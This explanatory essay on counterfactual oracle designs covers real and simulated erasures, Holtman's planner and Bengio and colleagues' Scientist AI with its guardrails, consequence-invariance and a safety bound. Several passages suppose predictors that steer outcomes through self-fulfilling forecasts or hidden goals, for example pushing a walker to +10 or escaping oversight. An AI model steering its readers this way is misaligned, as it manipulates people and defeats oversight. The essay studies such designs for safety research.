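Real erasures deprive readers of some answers and give the oracle few labels. They train it to predict what will happen if nobody reads its forecast. A system with a good enough model of the world might predict this without anyone hiding an answer, and people could then read everything it produces. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2019. These designs avoid the shortage of labels, but without erasures nobody observes what happens when a forecast goes unread, so nobody can check the answers against it.

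### An erasure signal in the record

The sequence predictor that Armstrong described in 2019 stays closest to the original oracle. It gets no reward and only continues a series of observations. If h is the series so far and e is the signal that marks an erasure, the predictor reports the observation o with the highest probability

P(o | h, e)

The predictor's own forecast appears nowhere in this expression, so the answer describes the unread world.

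The predictor can also learn from read episodes, which belong to the same series and show how companies, banks and markets behave. They just don't show what follows the signal, and an erasure rate of 1% provides a few examples of that. If no erasure has ever happened, operators can still insert the signal by hand, but the predictor has no evidence of what it means. It might treat the signal as a stray character and continue the series as usual. It would then predict the world in which its answer is read, and answer 10.5 for the company with an unread profit of 6. So the design can work with fewer erasures, but it probably still needs some.

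Leaving out the reward also doesn't settle which aims training will produce. Developers still have to train the predictor, presumably by adjusting it to reduce its errors, and the dispute between Hubinger and Dai about far-sighted models applies there too.

### A copy of the world in which nobody reads the answer

In another 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues drew Armstrong and O'Rorke's oracle as a twin diagram, as Holtman notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). The diagram contains two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and may act on it and one where nobody sees it. Anything the answer can't influence, such as the weather, is the same in both. The reward depends on the answer and on the outcome in the copy where nobody sees it, so no path of arrows runs from the answer through the world to the reward.

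Suppose the oracle forecasts that the company will earn 10.5, and people read the forecast. The company then earns 10.5. In the other copy it earns 6, so under squared error the oracle loses (6 − 10.5)² = 20.25 points even though its forecast came true.

The diagram doesn't show operators how to find the outcome in the second copy. In an erased episode it is the real outcome, which is how Armstrong and O'Rorke get their labels. When people read the answer, someone has to estimate the second copy's outcome, most obviously by removing the forecast's effect from the real profit. If that estimate were exact, every read answer would yield a label too, adding 99 on average for each erasure at ε = 1%.

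An inexact estimate gives the answer some influence over its own label again. After a forecast of x, this company earns 4.2 + 0.6x, where 4.2 is 0.7 times its unread profit. To recover the unread profit, operators should subtract 0.6x and divide by 0.7. Suppose they underestimate how strongly investors react and subtract only 0.5x. Their estimate is then

(4.2 + 0.6x − 0.5x) / 0.7 = 6 + x/7

and a forecast of 7 gets a perfect mark, because the estimate also comes out at 7. The company would have earned 6. The forecast confirms itself after all, though only in the operators' books. If people react as unevenly as the customers in the bank run example, several forecasts could each earn a perfect mark.

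### Holtman's planner

Holtman's own design never uses the real outcome to score the answer. He describes the system with two diagrams, one of a learning world and one of a planning world. The learning world is the real one, in which the system shows answers on a screen and records what follows. A machine-learning component uses this record to build a prediction function L, which gives the probable next state of the world after the system shows a particular screen. The planning world is a simulation inside the system.

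1. It copies the present state of the world, s, into the planning world.
2. It uses L to project that state two time steps ahead. The people in the simulation see a blank screen throughout.
3. It looks up what the question asks about in the projected state s₂, and scores each possible answer a against it.
4. It shows the answer with the highest score on the real screen.

Holtman writes the reward as

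R = qual(a, ques(s)(s₂))

where ques(s) picks out the property that people asked about and qual measures how well the answer predicts it. The answer never enters the projection, so no choice of words can earn a higher score by changing what people do. Real people then read the answer, but nothing they do affects the reward. Writing about another design in the same paper, an agent with a stop button, Holtman warns against treating the two systems as one, because only the planning-world version has the reward function.

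Simulating the erasure saves a lot of time and money. The system can score an answer without waiting 90 days for the question to settle, and the funder who promised to test two random projects after an erasure could simulate that test too. But L then has to predict the results of projects nobody has tried, and those predictions are only as good as the model that makes them.

A system that answers every question never shows a blank screen, so its record has no data on what happens after one. Holtman points out this weakness himself, and he interprets Armstrong and O'Rorke's real erasures as a form of exploration, the random actions that a learning system takes to find out about things it hasn't tried.

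Suppose the system has recorded thousands of published forecasts for the company, some high and some low, and has learned that the profit is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the forecast. This formula is exactly right whenever people read the forecast. If the system treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero, it answers 4.2, but the right answer is 6. No number of episodes in which people read the forecast would reveal the mistake.

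Holtman suggests learning from answers to other questions. If people asked about rainfall last week, the answer gave them no information about the company, so last week's profit shows how the company does without a forecast. This could supply plenty of labels, but people may have reasons to ask about the company in some weeks and not in others. Suppose they mostly ask when it is in trouble and would earn 4 without a forecast, and rarely ask when it would earn 7. A system that learned only from the weeks when nobody asked about the company would forecast 7 for a company in trouble, unless its record also contained the signs of trouble. Random erasures avoid this problem because the draw doesn't depend on how the company is doing.

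### Putting the erasure into the question

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories about what caused the data. The other weighs these theories and estimates the probability of an answer Y given a question X. Users can include assumptions in X, such as an imagined erasure in which someone deletes the system's output at once and the output has no influence on the world. The assumption doesn't have to be true, but it has to be consistent with the system's knowledge.

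A conditional probability is a fraction:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

If the training data rule X out, the numerator and denominator of the conditional probability are both zero, and every number between 0 and 1 fits equally well. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could then lead the system to give whichever number best steers readers. They want a guardrail to reject these queries, and also queries that assume something very improbable, because small errors then have large effects on the answer.

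Suppose the assumption that the answer is erased has a probability of one in a million, and the right answer is 30%. If the system computed the numerator and denominator separately, an error of one in ten million in the numerator would move its answer to 20% or 40%. If operators really erased 1% of answers, the same error would move it by a thousandth of a percentage point. A system is therefore least able to predict what would happen after an erasure when its data show operators publishing every answer for years. Even a few real erasures would help by keeping the assumption possible.

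The assumption can also carry news that users didn't intend. Suppose operators never delete answers on purpose, but lose one in a thousand to ordinary faults and one in ten when the power grid collapses. If the chance of a collapse is 1%, the chance of a collapse given that an answer was lost is

(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 50%

Someone who asks about next week's economy "assuming that this answer is lost" would get a forecast that partly describes whatever caused the loss, such as a blackout. Users could avoid this by assuming that a random device deleted the answer, which is how Armstrong and O'Rorke's design actually erases answers.

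### Treating publication as an outside event

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave Scientist AI a formal treatment in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The part that estimates probabilities, which they call the Predictor and write as Q, has to approximate

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is a broad starting distribution that favours short explanations, D_n is a fixed set of n records, and P_n is the result of updating P_0 on those records by Bayes' rule. Each record counts either as a fact, such as a measurement or a finished proof, or as evidence that somebody made a claim. "The drug works" and "researchers wrote that the drug works" are therefore separate statements, and users can ask about either.

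This matters for predictions of human work. Someone who wants to know whether a drug works can ask that directly, instead of asking for the article researchers would write. A hostile AI that might have written the article then has no text with which to influence the reader.

The released prediction is a variable of its own, Q̃, separate from the Predictor's estimate. The Predictor must be able to answer questions of the form

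Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

where "do" stands for an intervention, a change that someone makes from outside. An intervention can affect later events but isn't evidence about earlier ones. If users ask what happens when someone sets Q̃ to "no prediction", the chance of a power failure stays at 1%. That query also yields the counterfactual oracle's answer, a forecast for the unread world. Bengio and colleagues use it as a baseline for judging harm, but they don't make it the answer that people normally read.

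The system instead releases a forecast that still holds after its release, meaning one that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃ = q))

This is a self-confirming prediction, and the bank run had three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. In the new design, a program outside the Predictor, called the Scaffold, chooses among them and must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. It could pick the forecast with the lowest predicted chance of a named harm, which here would be 10%. If no forecast satisfies the equation, the Scaffold can release the one that comes closest.

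A guardrail then compares releasing the forecast with releasing nothing. It measures harm as the increase in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose the chance of a bank run is 8% if the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing a 10% forecast that raises the chance to 10% increases the log-odds by 0.25, while printing a 60% forecast that raises it to 60% increases them by 2.85. With a limit of 0.5, the system would release the 10% forecast and withhold the other. With a limit of 0.2, it would release neither.

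Someone still selects a future this way, but that is easier to accept when the selection rule is a few lines of code that a regulator can read than when it is a by-product of a scoring formula. However, the people who write the rule need to anticipate the right harm. For example, a forecast of 10.5 for the company would pass any check for bank runs but mislead an investor about what the company earns on its own.

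### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

The criteria are of little use if the Predictor skews its estimates to bring about some outcome. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that depends on the effects of releasing a prediction. This covers the training objective, the updates and the choice of which saved version to keep. For example, a company would break the rule if it ran two versions for a month and kept the one whose published forecasts came true more often, because that test favours self-fulfilling forecasts. Operators may still add what happened after a release to the data for a later training run, as ordinary records. Scoring an erased answer should be compatible with the rule, since a hidden answer has no effects.

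They also define the idea formally, as a property that a system's answers should have. They offer this as a specification and not as a practical test that people could run on a finished system. Imagine shuffling possible futures in a way that leaves the past and all the starting probabilities unchanged. Write σ for the shuffle and σy for what an event y becomes under it. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

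Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The exact Bayesian answer P_n always has this property. Likewise, training must treat a Predictor and its shuffled version alike.

Their example is a walker on a numbered line who starts at zero and moves one step left or right at a time. In simplified form, whatever chance of a step to the right the predictor publishes becomes the real chance, as long as it lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is accurate, so requiring accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the walker. To bring the walker to +10, it would publish 75% whenever the walker is to the left of 10 and 25% whenever the walker is to the right.

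If left and right are swapped, the invariance requires the forecasts at +5 and −5 to add up to 100%. The steering predictor publishes 75% at both, so it isn't consequence-invariant. A predictor that kept pulling the walker back to zero would publish 25% at +5 and 75% at −5, which the invariance allows. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and point out that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the system's questions can express, which they don't analyse.

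### The safety bound and what it assumes

Their main theorem deals with Predictors that training hasn't yet brought close to the ideal. Take some harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. Sort all Predictors into bands with about the same training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous ones in any band among randomly initialized networks, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then at every step of training

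P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

The proof is short. The share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most C · R, so the average over all bands is too. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is true of any probability.

So the safety argument depends on the size of two numbers that Bengio and colleagues say nobody can compute directly in practice. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors got any one turn wrong and the errors were independent, the share that got all of them wrong would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The estimate relies on that independence, although the theorem doesn't require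 it. A network that misjudges one manipulative message will probably misjudge similar ones too, so the true share could be far larger.

They argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards harm, but they assume this bound rather than derive it. The consequence-invariance described in the previous section makes the assumption more plausible, but the proof doesn't use it. Finding many dangerous Predictors within one band could refute a claim about R, but finding none wouldn't confirm it. Sampling is also difficult where it matters most, because a randomly initialized network almost never predicts well enough to land in the low-loss bands that training reaches.

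The theorem measures harm by the ideal Predictor's own estimates, so it doesn't cover dangers that the data fail to reveal. It also assumes that the ideal Predictor would be safe enough behind the guardrail. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors influencing one another, as the two banks' oracles did. Nor does it cover harms that a single wrong prediction could easily cause, such as a forecast that starts a bank run. The guardrail and the Scaffold have to protect against such a forecast.

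### The designs compared

The table sets these designs beside the original oracle.

| Design | Scarce reward | Markable questions | Unread world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real erasure | Only erased answers give labels | A program must mark the answer against a real outcome | People observe it after each erasure |
| Sequence predictor | Every episode teaches something, but few show what follows the signal | The outcome must appear in the series | The forecast describes it when operators insert the signal |
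| Twin diagram | Every answer gives a label if someone can estimate the second copy | A program must mark the answer against a real or estimated outcome | Operators estimate it from the read world |
| Holtman's planner | No waiting for outcomes, but no record of a blank screen without real erasures | A program must score the answer against a simulated outcome | The model projects it for every question |
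| Scientist AI, 2025 | No reward from outcomes | Any consistent question about a true-or-false statement | The forecast describes it if users assume it |
| Scientist AI, 2026 | No reward from outcomes | Any true-or-false statement the system can express | It serves as a baseline, while released forecasts normally describe the read world |

Scientist AI would accept many questions that the original oracle can't learn from, such as whether an untried treatment works or why an ancient city fell. It could give probabilities for answers to both, because it is supposed to learn hidden causes from the evidence they left. But if nobody ever compares a probability with an outcome, its accuracy depends entirely on the training that produced it, and the marker was meant to make that comparison.

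### Safer premises and missing data

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* objects that the counterfactuals people know how to implement are less safe than the ones they don't. In the earlier example of rival oracles, operators can erase their own oracle's answer, but if a second oracle keeps publishing, the first still forecasts about 10.39 for the company. The safer forecast, 6, is for a world in which nobody reads any oracle's answer, and creating that world would require every oracle's owner to join the same draw.

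An imagined erasure can easily include that condition, because users only have to assume that nobody reads any oracle's forecast this month. But no episode takes place in such a world, so the system has no record of one to learn from. The further the imagined world is from anything that has happened, the more the answer depends on how the system extrapolates.

The same paper's distinction between consequence-blind and consequence-aware oracles also applies here. One system may answer as if the assumption were true, while another ignores it and predicts what will happen once people read the answer. Both would get the same scores on past questions.

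Bengio and colleagues could reply that the Bayesian answer to a consistent question is unique, so a well-trained Predictor cannot give a different one. That is true of P_n, but a real network only approximates P_n. They suggest teaching the network about interventions with examples generated from its own causal models. If those models are wrong about how people react to an AI's forecasts, the examples will be wrong too.

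### Checking an imagined answer

Operators can check part of the system's model without any erasures. They can ask what the profit will be if they publish a forecast of 6, publish it, and see whether the company earns the 7.8 that the system predicted. A system that often gets this wrong has a poor model of how its readers respond. But a system that always gets it right may still wrongly predict that the company would earn 4.2 with no forecast, as the blank screen example showed.

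Records from before the system existed are more informative, since nobody was reading its forecasts then. They make a reasonable test when the system first goes into service, but become less useful as people come to rely on it. The retailer that dismissed its own forecasters no longer resembles the one in the old records, and a forecast for a week without the system would have to account for that.

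The remaining check is to hide some answers at random and see what happens. This takes far fewer erasures than training does. Suppose that profits scatter around the best possible forecast with a standard deviation of 2 million, and that operators want to know whether the system's forecasts for the unread world are 1.8 million too low on average, which is the error in the blank-screen example. A margin of 0.9 million is enough to tell, and the number of erasures it takes is

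(1.96 × 2 / 0.9)² ≈ 19

If operators erase 0.1% of answers before anyone reads them, they would need about 19,000 questions to get 19 erasures. That would take 190 days at 100 questions a day, plus the time for the last questions to settle. The result would hold only for questions like those in the sample, so 19 good forecasts of company profits would be weak evidence about forecasts of bank runs. Operators would still need real erasures for each kind of question they care about, including those where an erasure does a lot of harm, such as flood warnings.

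Bengio and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They suggest creating small artificial situations in which a prediction influences the outcome it predicts, and adding the results to the data. Their 2026 paper reports no experiments and leaves the testing of its assumptions to future work. It mentions one trial that would take less compute, fine-tuning an existing language model with their objective and their kind of data, although the design calls for training from scratch.

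Armstrong and O'Rorke's 26 fictional companies would make a good first test for any of these designs. Researchers could publish varied forecasts for all 26 and record the profits, but hide forecasts for only 13 of them. A system that understood the set-up would notice that

unread profit = (read profit − 0.6 × forecast) / 0.7

and could then give the unread profits of the other 13 without a single erasure there. One formula governs all the companies, so this is about as easy as the problem gets. If a system fails at it, there is little reason to trust its account of an election in which nobody read its forecast.
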